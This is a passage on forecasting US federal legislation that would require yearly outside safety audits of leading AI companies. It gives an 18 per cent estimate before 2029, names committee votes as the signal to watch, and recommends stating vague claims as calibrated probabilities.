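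The first row lowers the estimate if companies keep their promise. Prompt hiring would help create the auditors that a law would depend on, but it would also let opponents argue that no law is needed. The second effect seems slightly stronger, because Congress would have a better argument for requiring audits if companies broke their promise.

The committee vote is the most important event to watch. If no committee has approved an audit requirement by the end of 2027, the estimate should drop below 18 per cent, because half of the available time will be gone and contested bills are harder to pass in a presidential election year such as 2028.

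At 18 per cent, a critic can just about go on calling the measure "unrealistic", since a fair translation of that word runs from 1 to 20 per cent. But a listener could easily hear 2 per cent, and would have no way to learn what the critic thinks stands in the way. The claim is more useful in this form:

*There is about an 18 per cent chance that, before 1 January 2029, federal law will require the leading AI companies to have yearly outside safety audits, mainly because both parties have sponsored such a requirement but Congress has not settled whether it should override state laws.*
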